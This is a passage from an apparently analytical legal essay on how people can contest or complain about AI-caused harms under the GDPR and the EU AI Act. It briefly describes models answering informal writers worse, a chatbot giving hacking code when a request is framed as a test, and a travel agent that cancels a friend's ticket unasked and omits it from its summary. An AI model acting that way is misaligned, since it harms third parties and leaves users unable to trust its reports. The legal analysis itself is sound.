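They argue that common explanation methods are too weak to overturn a decision. One method gives a rejected loan applicant a counterfactual, a slightly different set of data that would have led to approval. If a nearly identical applicant would have received the loan, she may reasonably suspect a mistake. But the mistake could be the imaginary applicant's approval rather than her refusal. The difference can also be justified, for example if she is 17 and the other applicant is 18.

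This does not fit easily with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which such an explanation may be enough. The two are easier to reconcile when the data are false, as with the loan applicant's cleared debt, because the explanation then shows which entry to correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider false data one of three kinds of evidence strong enough to reverse a decision. They recommend letting people see the data used about them and query the model with corrected values. If the true values would have led to a different result, the organisation has to reverse its decision unless it is prepared to doubt its own model.

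Disagreement among equally good models also counts. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, and models that perform equally well overall can disagree about one person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If her true features warrant a refusal, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if they warrant approval, 70 are. A model picked at random from the 100 is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 30 percent, assuming that her data are correct. The general rule is

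θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse),

where θ is the lowest possible probability of error. An even split gives 50 percent, and the lender might as well have tossed a coin.

The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her drafts and handwritten notes. The flag may have been right given the features the software had, but those features were incomplete. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, in the ideal case where models make the best possible use of their data, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

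This work was not about language models, and its three kinds of evidence do not apply to them equally well. A reviewer can easily produce disagreement by running the prompt again, shuffling the CVs or trying another model. If an employer invites ten people and an applicant ranks third in one run and fourteenth in the next, the ranking is a poor reason to reject her. However, the formula does not apply directly, because repeated answers from one model are not a sample of equally good models. They show that the ranking is unstable, but not how likely it is to be wrong.

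The effect of correcting false data is also harder to test with a general-purpose model. A lender can change one field and see whether the result changes. If a chatbot misread the dates on a CV and ranks the applicant higher once they are corrected, the improvement might come from the correction or from chance. To find out, the reviewer would need to run each version several times with the original prompt and the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced by then. An employer that keeps no record of its prompts cannot do this.

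New evidence is much simpler to review, because the reviewer can consider it without the model. Article 22 already lets people express their point of view, and Freiesleben and colleagues connect this with the right to submit additional information. If a chatbot ranked the applicants, a sensible reviewer would probably set the ranking aside and read the applicant's CV together with anything she has added. This would meet the Hamburg standard's requirement that the reviewer be able to override the machine, but not its requirement that the reviewer understand the machine's logic.

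The paper argues that the GDPR may already give people a right to these forms of evidence, partly because recital 71 calls on controllers to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. It acknowledges that training several models is costly and that letting people query them could expose trade secrets, but replies that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions it cannot help people contest. No court has gone that far, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires much less.

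### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's article on automated decisions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut what businesses spend on complying with the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission's text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. The list kept the three existing exceptions and added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

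That addition would have settled a point on which regulators and lawyers differ, in companies' favour. Under the Commission's wording, the Austrian energy supplier's case would not have depended on how many employees it needed to check applications by hand, and the recruiter with 200 CVs could have argued that she did not have to show why she had not read them. The people she rejected would still have had the right to human intervention, but it would have mattered more whether they used it. The benefits office would have gained little, because it needs a law in any case. The change would not have affected the false statement or the unreleased model, since neither involves a decision.

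The member states removed the proposal in the draft of their first compromise text, which EDRi discussed in March 2026. EDRi still wanted the whole package rejected, partly because a new rule would make it easier for companies to develop AI with personal data on the basis of their own "legitimate interest". In their accounts of the Council's final position, The Brussels Times and the Society for Computers & Law list changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22.

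White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council will now enter trilogue, its closed negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. Parliament still has to settle its own position and could revive the change to Article 22, and the Commission can defend its original text in the talks.

The Council of the EU also wants a new Article 25a, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A benefits office that replaces claimants' names with codes before sending its files to a model provider would still be handling personal data, and so would a provider that works only on its behalf. A provider that receives the coded files as an independent recipient might not be, and the claimants would then have no data protection rights against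 it.

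## Complaint and explanation rights in the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, the company that developed a model usually has no obligations to a job applicant whom an employer rejected with the model's help. The AI Act does place duties on such companies, so people who cannot get a review might hope to enforce those duties instead. Holistic AI's *Section 4*, part of a compliance company's guide to the Act, describes the Act's section on remedies, which has only three articles, as the part that individuals can invoke directly. Article 85 lets anyone complain about a breach of the Act, Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them, and Article 87 protects whistleblowers.

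### An explanation without a review

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes software for scoring borrowers, pricing life and health insurance, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

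Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in one useful way, because it also covers decisions that a machine did not make alone. A benefits claimant whose caseworker properly examined the AI system's draft refusal could still use Article 86 to ask what the draft contributed to the decision.

Article 86 entitles the affected person only to an explanation from the deployer, not to a new decision or a hearing of her side. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, likewise wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The challenge has to rest on some other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

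The right to an explanation in Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a person refused by software alone can demand an explanation under the GDPR, so Article 86 matters mainly where a human took part in the decision. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, Article 86 will probably have limited practical impact for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. Hospes and colleagues found no case law on Article 86 in February 2025, though the Court of Justice had received a first request for a ruling, in Yettel Bulgaria, in November 2024.

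General-purpose models fit poorly into the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so a chatbot sold for general use does not count as recruitment software. Article 25 partly closes this gap, because a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. An employer that sets up a chatbot to screen all its applications would probably take on those duties, and as the deployer it would also owe rejected applicants an explanation. It is less clear whether a single recruiter who uploads 200 CVs to a chatbot has changed its purpose in the same way.

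### What the delay means for Article 86

In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the unfinished proposal to change the GDPR. The first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

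The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns companies in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming a blanket postponement. Article 86, for example, has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which kept its original date. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the same date in a consumer manual published before the delay (Sozialministerium, 2025).

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A loan applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. Her bank could reply that the list has no legal effect without Article 6, which also exempts some of the systems on it. The bank's argument looks stronger, though the legislators did not address the point. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 will probably get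 one only if the deployer is willing or the GDPR requires it. People whom the GDPR does not help, because a human made the final decision, lose the most. The 2028 date applies to product systems, which Article 86 does not cover, so it does not affect these people.

Many of them will have to wait longer, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore sell one copy of its scoring software in 2027 and still sell the unchanged product to new banks in 2030, and the banks' customers would have no right under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits claimant, unlike the loan applicant, has a final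 date. Products built on general-purpose models may lose this exemption sooner if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

### Complaints by anyone

Article 85 has a much lower threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, a law firm's copy of the text, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on the market follow the rules. The law firm Steptoe notes that the complainant needs no specific interest, so a neighbour, trade union or competitor with such grounds can complain about a bank's software without having applied for a loan.

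The market surveillance authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the authority to investigate. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant who hears nothing from a data protection authority for three months can take the authority to court. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems, so people in some countries may not yet have anywhere to complain.

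The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the relevant authority for the best-known chatbots. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave it sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about OpenAI's design of ChatGPT would normally go to the AI Office, whereas a complaint about an employer that uses ChatGPT to rank applicants would go to the national authority.

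The European Commission has an online tool for complaints about the systems the AI Office oversees. Complainants must give their names, describe the alleged infringement in detail and state the country in which "the incident" occurred. The AI Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit and may, with their consent, pass it to another authority. If the complaint is admissible, the Office may use its powers, including inspections and fines, but it does not have to. But if a national authority sends a reasoned request about one of these systems, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. Persuading a national authority to make such a request may therefore be a private complainant's most effective option.

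The right to complain can help people who are not the subject of any decision. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and bans the sale of systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. A woman whose classmate used an app to make a fake nude image from her photograph could complain about the app, and the authority could order its provider to add safeguards. She would still need other laws to get the image removed.

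### Complaints about a model

The AI Act treats a chatbot as a system and regulates the general-purpose model inside it separately. Articles 53 to 55 require model providers, among other duties, to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission's complaint tool expressly excludes complaints about infringements of these articles.

Article 85 does not contain this exclusion, since it covers infringements of the Act in general. The case for the Commission's position rests on the structure of the Act. Complaints go to market surveillance authorities, but Article 88 reserves the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. The legislators also included a separate right to complain about model providers in Article 89(2), which would have been unnecessary if Article 85 already gave everyone that right.

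That separate right belongs to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model. They can use it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July. A company has to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, which obligations it believes the model provider has breached, and why. The Commission promises to examine the information and to tell the company if the complaint is ineligible. It does not promise an investigation, and the text of the article reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 89* does not require one.

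Downstream providers can complain about any breach of the three articles, including a failure to evaluate a dangerous model. They are usually interested in the technical documentation they need for their products, and they have a good reason to keep quiet about the rest. A small software company that complained would be putting its name to an accusation against a supplier it cannot easily replace. According to PPC Land, the accused provider can see the files when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps them for 10 years after closing them.

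A campaign group might try to qualify as a downstream provider by releasing a simple app built on the model, because the Act also counts those who offer a system for free as providers. The Commission could object that the app was only a pretext, although Article 89(2) sets no minimum size or turnover.

### Experts and insiders

Article 90 is the only one of these routes that does not depend on an infringement. Under it, the AI Act's scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) announced their appointment in June for two-year terms.

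An alert does not force the Commission to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The explanatory paragraph in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* uses stronger wording, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot oblige the Commission to use its powers. The Commission would still find it awkward to ignore an alert from appointed experts, especially as the Board would know about it.

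The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to the provider of a system that the AI Office supervises. For example, an engineer who has seen her employer skip a safety evaluation could use it. It is the only one of the Commission's three reporting channels that accepts anonymous reports. According to PPC Land, a secure inbox lets the whistleblower answer questions and follow progress without revealing who she is. The AI Office promises strict confidentiality but has made no comparable commitment to investigate reports.

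### A hospital administrator and an unsafe model

An IT administrator at a regional hospital discovers that a leading chatbot will write working code for breaking into the hospital's patient records if she calls the request a test. She is convinced that the model is unsafe, though nobody has attacked the hospital.

There is no decision about her to review or explain, so the GDPR's review right and Article 86 do not help her. Her national market surveillance authority will probably send her to the AI Office, because the chatbot's provider also developed the model. The Office's form has a field for the country of the incident, but no incident has happened. It also has a field for the rule the provider has broken, and she will struggle to find one that applies to the chatbot as a system, because the Act's bans do not cover help with hacking and a general chatbot is not on the high-risk list.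 Her complaint is that the developer has not done enough about systemic risk, and the form excludes such complaints. Asking her national authority to write to Brussels for her would not solve this, since the four-month reply also concerns systems.

Other people could take the matter further. The hospital may draft discharge letters with a program that runs on the same model, and the company that makes the program could file a complaint using her evidence if it were willing to accuse its supplier. She could write to a member of the scientific panel, who need not reply. She probably cannot use the whistleblower tool, because using a product at work is hardly a professional connection to its developer, although a contractor who tests the model could report the same flaw. She can also write informally to the AI Office, or write to the developer, which could fix the problem fastest, but neither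 would have to give her a decision.

Recital 170 of the EU AI Act states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights the use of AI systems has harmed. For a refused loan applicant, this is a fair description of the law on paper, but it overstates how well the remedies work in practice. OQ complained about her SCHUFA score in 2018, and the Court of Justice did not rule until 2023.

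The claim is irrelevant to the administrator, because nobody has yet used the model to harm her. The recital also states that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act should be able to complain to the relevant authority, but the Commission offers the public no such channel for breaches of the model rules. The AI Office has limited staff, most members of the public cannot test a frontier model, and the scientific panel can tell a serious warning from a rumour. These reasons for keeping the channel closed justify sorting complaints, but they would not justify turning away a hospital administrator who can attach the code.

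## Harms that no identified person can claim for

The hospital administrator had found a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, but a general-purpose model can also do harm, perhaps a great deal of it, without anyone being able to come forward as the person harmed. The company may hold no personal data. Each person's loss may be too small to be worth pursuing. Or people may have suffered serious losses but be unable to show that the model, rather than something else, caused their own. These obstacles are independent, so a law that removes one may leave the others in place.

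### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, divides the harms of AI into individual, collective and societal ones. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right. Her main example is a facial recognition system biased against people of colour. A man who faces discrimination because of it suffers individual harm. The collective harm is only the sum of the harms to everyone in his position, who may be strangers to each other.

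Societal harm concerns a different interest, the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Everyone has this interest, whatever their skin colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them. Adding up the victims' losses misses this harm, because the total includes only the people subjected to the system and only their interest in not being discriminated against.

Smuha makes the same argument about elections and public administration. A campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters wrongs each voter it deceives, but it also damages the election for those it never targeted. A claimant unjustifiably refused a benefit may be able to challenge the refusal under one of her own rights, such as the right to a fair trial or the right to privacy, which was at stake in the Dutch SyRI case about software for detecting welfare fraud. But if officials cannot judge whether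 the software applies the law correctly, they can no longer answer properly for the legality of their decisions, which also affects people who have never claimed a benefit.

Smuha's argument is mainly about who can go to court, so it holds even if we treat the societal harm of an unfair election as the sum of the harms to individual voters. A manipulated voter may have a claim under data protection law, but a voter who merely had to live with the result has none, however we classify the loss.

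The individual and societal effects can even go in opposite directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a paper on hallucination and regulation, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 authors wrote stories with or without generative AI. The stories written with AI were more fluent but more alike. Each author may have gained something, so the sum of the individual effects could well be positive, while readers as a whole got less variety. It is doubtful that this is harm in Smuha's sense, since nobody wronged anyone. An experiment with short stories also cannot show what happens to a culture.

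### Groups formed by prediction

If a chatbot falsely describes a man as a convicted fraudster, he can at least demand a correction under the GDPR. If it says instead that people from his home town tend to be dishonest, it has produced no personal data about him, but a landlord who believes the claim may still turn him away. That rejection would probably fall outside Article 22, because the chatbot gave the landlord only general information and never assessed the applicant.

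The same difficulty arises when a system sorts people into groups that exist only in its predictions. Nikiforov (2025), in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, calls these inferred groups and distinguishes them from organised groups, such as associations and minorities that know they exist, and from groups that legislators have singled out as vulnerable, such as children. A shorter version on the blog Transformative Private Law gives the examples "likely defaulters" and "susceptible users". People can move in and out of such a group as the data change, usually without knowing that they belong to it. They therefore cannot organise, and a court would have trouble listing them.

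Nikiforov argues that the EU's three main routes to a remedy miss these groups for different reasons. The GDPR gives rights to people who can be identified from the data, so someone harmed by a pattern that a company found in anonymised data cannot use them. The EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of others, protects only consumers. The AI Act refers repeatedly to risks for "persons or groups of persons", but the remedy it offers is individual complaints, and it leaves collective enforcement to the same directive.

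He is a little too critical of the AI Act, since a trade union can file a complaint under Article 85 without naming any worker. But a complaint brings no compensation, which is his main concern.

His examples of people outside the consumer route are workers scored by software, students ranked by an admissions system and welfare recipients flagged for fraud. These people still have some protection. An organisation that attaches a label to a named person is processing her personal data, and after the SCHUFA ruling the label may itself be a decision if the organisation relies on it strongly enough. A flagged welfare recipient can then ask for a human review. But the reviewer checks only whether the label fits her, so she cannot use the review to contest whether the office should treat everyone with that label as a suspect.

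The gap is widest where nobody links the model's label to a named person. Suppose a pharmacy chain gives a model only anonymised sales figures and asks which branches to close. The model labels some districts "low future demand", the chain closes its branches there, and a 78-year-old woman now has to travel six kilometres for her medicine. The decision affects her seriously, but the chain holds no data linking her to it and decided nothing about her in particular.

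Language models may form such groups without being instructed to. Li and colleagues report research in which models gave worse answers to people who wrote informally or with mistakes, an effect known as sandbagging. A user who writes poor English would belong to this group for as long as she types. If she has no account, the provider may be unable to link the answer to her. She would not notice that her answer was worse, because she never sees the better one another user received. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, so current models may behave differently, but users still have no easy way to check.

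### Losses too small to pursue

A harm can go unclaimed even when the company could easily identify the victims. A shopping assistant built on a general-purpose model could steer its users towards slightly more expensive products, costing each of them two euros a year. With ten million users (an invented number), the total would be 20 million euros. The company would have every user's name and purchases, but nobody would hire a lawyer over two euros, and most users would not even email to complain.

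Even a person who knows about the harm may find it too small to be worth challenging, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. Article 22 also sets a legal threshold, and small price differences normally fall below it, so the shoppers would have no right to review even if one of them wanted to use it.

Li and colleagues consider this a basic limit of the article, not a matter of where to draw the line. A test based on how seriously a decision affects one person leaves out small effects spread over many people. They add that Article 22 concerns the outcomes of decisions, whereas language models often influence what people think. If an answer persuades someone to give up a good pension plan, the effect on him is serious, but he made the decision himself. The shopping assistant could fall outside the article on either ground, because the loss is small and the customer made the purchase.

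Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with effects that no customer would report as a loss. For example, people who use the same few models for information may gradually come to hold more similar views. The paper cites a comparison of 21 models from seven providers that found measurable political leanings. This is evidence that the models have leanings, but not that users adopt them, and the paper presents the convergence of beliefs as a possibility.

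Another harm is that people lose skills they no longer practise. The paper cites a study by MIT researchers who measured the brain activity of 54 participants while they wrote. Those who used a language model had lower brain connectivity and felt less strongly that the text was their own. A study of this size can suggest a danger but cannot establish that a population is losing the ability to write.

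Even if stronger evidence appeared, it is hard to imagine who would complain. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays has chosen to do so and saves an evening each time. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem. People agree to a practice because it benefits them personally, and their consent can undermine others' attempts to invoke the same right on their behalf. She mainly has personal data in mind, where someone who shares her own data for a free service may make it possible to target a person who shared nothing.

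Li and colleagues also suspect that individual rights could make convergence worse. Regulators have treated accuracy, which the GDPR requires of personal data, as the main answer to hallucination, meaning false or misleading output that a model presents with confidence. If regulators define accuracy narrowly, developers have a reason to prefer safe answers that match the dominant view. They call this the accuracy paradox. The argument seems plausible for history or politics, where people disagree about what the accurate answer is. But ChatGPT's claim that the Norwegian father was a murderer was indisputably false, and a stricter duty of accuracy would not have suppressed any valuable point of view in his case.

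### A cause that nobody can trace in one person

Some people know exactly what they have lost, and the loss is serious enough to sue over, but they may still be unable to show that the model caused it.

Suppose twenty million people use a hypothetical chatbot for health questions, and it is slightly too reassuring about some symptoms. As a result, 1.05% of them receive a late diagnosis of a serious illness, instead of the 1.00% who would have without it.

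| | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late diagnoses without the model | 20,000,000 × 1.00% | 200,000 |
| Late diagnoses with the model | 20,000,000 × 1.05% | 210,000 |
| Late diagnoses the model caused | 210,000 − 200,000 | 10,000 |

The probability that the model caused any one patient's late diagnosis is therefore 10,000 ÷ 210,000, or about 4.8%. On this evidence alone, no patient can show a higher probability, because nothing distinguishes the 10,000 whom the model harmed from the other 200,000.

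More careful records of outcomes would not show which individuals were harmed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a methodological paper, explains that each person could have had one outcome with a treatment and another without it, but we can observe at most one of them. If a patient used the chatbot, we cannot observe how the same year would have gone for them without it. Researchers get around this by comparing groups, which lets them estimate the effect on a group but not on a particular person in it.

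If *r* is the risk with the model divided by the risk without it, the share of cases that the model caused is

(*r* − 1) ÷ *r*.

In the example *r* is 1.05, but the share exceeds one half only if *r* is greater than 2. This matters in courts that ask whether something was more likely than not the cause. The American legal blog Schachtman Law quotes a 1994 manual for US judges that stated this threshold explicitly, and notes that the next edition was more nuanced. If a court applied the threshold strictly, the chatbot would have to push the risk above 2.00% and cause more than 200,000 late diagnoses before its users could win on statistics.

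A much smaller product could be easier to sue. If good studies showed that an app with 1,000 users raises the same risk from 1% to 3%, the app would have caused about 20 of 30 late diagnoses, and each patient could show a probability of about 67% that it caused theirs. Its maker would face claims it could lose, unlike the company that harmed 10,000 people. The outcome depends on how much the risk rises for each user, and popular general-purpose models can do great damage through very small increases.

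South Korea's Supreme Court was also cautious about statistics in Decision 2011Da22092, which *Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses. The court held that, for diseases with many possible causes, a statistical link shows that exposure to a risk factor raises the risk. It does not necessarily show that the factor caused the disease in a particular person, who may have been exposed to other risks. Late diagnoses also have many causes, such as long waiting lists and patients ignoring their symptoms.

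The 4.8% probability is a minimum. If the chatbot caused 30,000 late diagnoses and prevented 20,000 others with good advice, the totals in the table would be the same, but it would have caused about 14% of the cases. Timing can also hide harm. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example in which one twin from each of two pairs is exposed to a danger. The exposure makes one twin die earlier, but his unexposed twin also dies before the study ends, and the other pair survives. The exposed and unexposed groups each have one death among two people, so the comparison suggests no effect. A patient may therefore have a stronger case than she can prove.

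She may also have her own evidence, such as a saved conversation in which the chatbot told her that her chest pain was harmless, an hour before she cancelled a doctor's appointment. The average for 20 million users is then weak evidence about her case. The obstacle is greatest when the effect builds up over hundreds of ordinary conversations, none of which stands out.

Smuha describes a further difficulty, which lawyers call the problem of many hands. Components from different companies, several people within the organisation that uses the system, or a whole network of organisations may contribute to a harmful result. If the chatbot caused harm, the model's developer, the company that wrote its instructions and the publisher of a web page it relied on might share the blame. Societal harm also tends to appear only after some time, when the models concerned may no longer be in use.

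### When pooled records reveal the victims

Some of these harms look diffuse only because nobody has combined the records. *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* (2025) describes data harms such as identity theft, financial loss and reputational damage as structural and collective, but adds that individuals experience them in concrete ways. In the case of the shopping assistant, an authority could use the company's own records to calculate what each customer overpaid and order refunds without customers having to prove their losses.

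Pooling can reveal discrimination in a similar way. A woman whom an employer's chatbot ranks low cannot tell whether her sex played a part. A researcher with 10,000 applications could compare men and women with similar qualifications. If the women ranked much lower, each would have a reason to bring a discrimination claim, and the employer would have her name on file. Pooling might even identify members of a predicted group, if the organisation kept enough information to find them.

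Pooling data across the health chatbot's users can show that it causes harm, but not which users it harmed. If researchers compared its 20 million users with 20 million similar people who do not use it, chance would typically shift the difference between the two groups by about 640 cases, so a difference of 10,000 would be unmistakable. In samples of 10,000 people each, they would expect 105 cases among users and 100 among non-users, a difference that chance could easily explain. A single hospital would never notice the problem, but a national health service might.

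Finding similar groups for that comparison is difficult, because people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may already be sicker or may have more trouble getting an appointment. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns that in many practical situations researchers should assume that substantial bias of this kind remains. Here the effect is so small that even a modest bias could hide it or make it appear when it doesn't exist. The researchers would also have to link chat records with medical records, and both can contain sensitive personal data.

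The provider could do better by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a more cautious version of the model and comparing the results, although it would need some way of learning who was diagnosed late. Random assignment removes most of the doubt about whether the groups are similar. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, so the company best placed to measure the harm has the least interest in finding it. Smuha describes a knowledge gap in which the opacity of AI systems keeps individuals from noticing harm or showing its cause. In this example, the gap also affects regulators.

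### Rules that do not need a known victim

Legislators can still respond to a harm when no one can bring a claim under Article 22. They have dealt with untraceable causes before, including in cases of cancer among workers exposed to radiation. Doctors cannot distinguish a cancer caused by radiation from one that would have appeared anyway. According to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, the US National Institutes of Health first estimated in 1985 how probable it was that exposure had caused a given cancer. Officials can use these estimates when they decide how to compensate workers, and international organisations published guidance on such compensation schemes in 2010.

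A legislator could go further and make a provider pay in proportion to the probability that its model caused the harm. If each late diagnosis in the example costs 1,000 euros, each of the 210,000 patients would receive about 48 euros. The provider would pay 10 million euros in total, equal to the cost of the harm it caused. This would compensate victims poorly, because they would get less than a twentieth of their loss and most of the money would go to patients the model did not harm. It could still give the provider a good reason to fix the model. However, it would require an agreed estimate of the risk. Radiation researchers have decades of exposure data, but nobody yet has comparable data for chatbots.

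Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to create a high risk "to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", whether or not anyone has complained. Li and colleagues object that this still ties the assessment to effects on individuals. The assessment does not address how repeated answers that are not inaccurate could erode people's skills or the variety of their opinions.

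The wording is broader than that criticism suggests, because it covers all natural persons, including those whose data the controller does not process. The assessment could therefore deal with the voter whom nobody targeted. The criticism is stronger when many organisations together cause the effect. If many schools introduce the same writing assistant, each could correctly find that its own use poses little risk to any pupil, yet together they could change how a generation writes. No school would be responsible for assessing the combined effect.

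Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act on similar grounds, because it assessed high-risk systems one at a time and not by the cumulative effect of their use. She also noted that it gave citizens and organisations no right to complain, though Article 85 of the final Act has since added one. Individual rights can sometimes protect more than their wording suggests, as in the Dutch Urgenda case of 2019 on climate policy. But Smuha points out that such cases typically require some proof of individual harm, so she wants additional rules modelled on environmental law.

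Two other EU laws address effects on society more directly. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks to fundamental rights. Li and colleagues call this a good starting point but find it unclear how rights formulated before language models would apply to subtler kinds of discrimination. The AI Act imposes systemic-risk duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the pharmacy customer and the late-diagnosed patient cannot use a review right against those providers.

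Those duties help only with the risks that providers have to look for. According to Li and colleagues, the code of practice for these models names dangers such as cybercrime and chemical weapons but not hallucination. It is reasonable to put weapons first, because a single attack could kill thousands of people, but a provider could follow the list conscientiously and never count the 10,000 late diagnoses.

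## Actions that AI agents take on a user's behalf

The patients in the last example could not show that a chatbot had harmed them. The harm an AI agent does is often obvious, because someone has lost a ticket or an appointment. But the agent was acting for somebody else, so the person harmed may not know that a machine cancelled the booking or whom to ask for a review.

### A cancelled ticket

Lena has booked flights to Lisbon for herself and three friends, who each paid her 180 euros. She now wants to go a week later and asks an agent in a travel company's app to change the booking. The travel company, which is the deployer, built the agent on a model from an AI company, which is the provider. Lena is the user, and Omar, one of the friends, is the third party. The airline's website can only change the date for everyone on a booking, so anyone who isn't coming must be removed first.

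| Step | Lena (user) | Travel company (deployer) | AI company (provider) | Omar (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for the new dates and allows 250 euros in fees | Has set what its agent may do without asking | Has trained the model and knows nothing of the trip | Has told the group chat that the new dates are "tricky, let me check with work" |
| Reading the chat | Has given the app access to her messages | Its agent collects the friends' replies | Its model classifies Omar's reply as a refusal | Is still checking |
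| Comparing fees | Is doing something else | Its agent finds a fee of 320 euros for four people and 240 for three | Its model selects the option for three | Is still checking |
| Cancellation | Does not see it | Its agent cancels Omar's ticket and moves the other three | Its model generates the instructions | Loses his ticket without a refund |
| Summary | Reads that the trip has moved for 240 euros | Its agent files the airline's email about Omar | Its model leaves Omar out of the summary | Finds out when he tries to check in |

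Lena decided only the dates for all four travellers, and she would expect to tell her friends about them herself. Omar was left behind because of how the model interpreted his message, combined with Lena's limit on fees. She never decided to leave him behind, and no employee of either company saw it happen. The airline did not evaluate Omar either. Its website accepted a valid booking reference and sent the confirmation to the address on the booking, which was Lena's. Nobody was going to tell Omar, because Lena was the only person involved who knew him, and she did not know he had been left behind.

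Omar meets several of the conditions for review more clearly than the loan applicant does. The agent used his personal data to assess whether he would travel, and no human checked the result. Cancelling his ticket had a legal effect because it ended his right to fly, whereas refusing a loan usually has no such effect. But he has difficulty finding an organisation that is obliged to answer him.

### Existing rules, applied to agents

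Data protection authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom hold that existing law already covers agents. The Spanish authority's guidance, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), treats an agent as a means that an organisation chooses for processing personal data, so the organisation remains responsible for the operations the agent carries out. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes this as a distinction between execution and responsibility.

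The AEPD does not regard every use of an agent as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its example of a use that falls outside the article is an agent that looks for events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. Whether the article applies depends on the effect on the person and how far a human really intervenes. Besides decisions with legal effects, it covers those that could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or exclude or discriminate against them.

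The AEPD also has a category for "other automated actions", which can harm people without falling under Article 22. For example, an agent that sends an email or transfers a file may disclose somebody's personal data. The AEPD wants organisations to manage such risks in advance, in particular by making certain actions reversible. This is sensible, but if an agent sends someone's data to the wrong address, it gives that person no right to have the action reviewed.

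The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents on 8 January 2026 (Gupte, 2026, *ICO Tech Futures Report*). In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO reminds organisations that people have a right to know about important automated decisions, to contest them and to ask for human intervention. It acknowledges that developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but says they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

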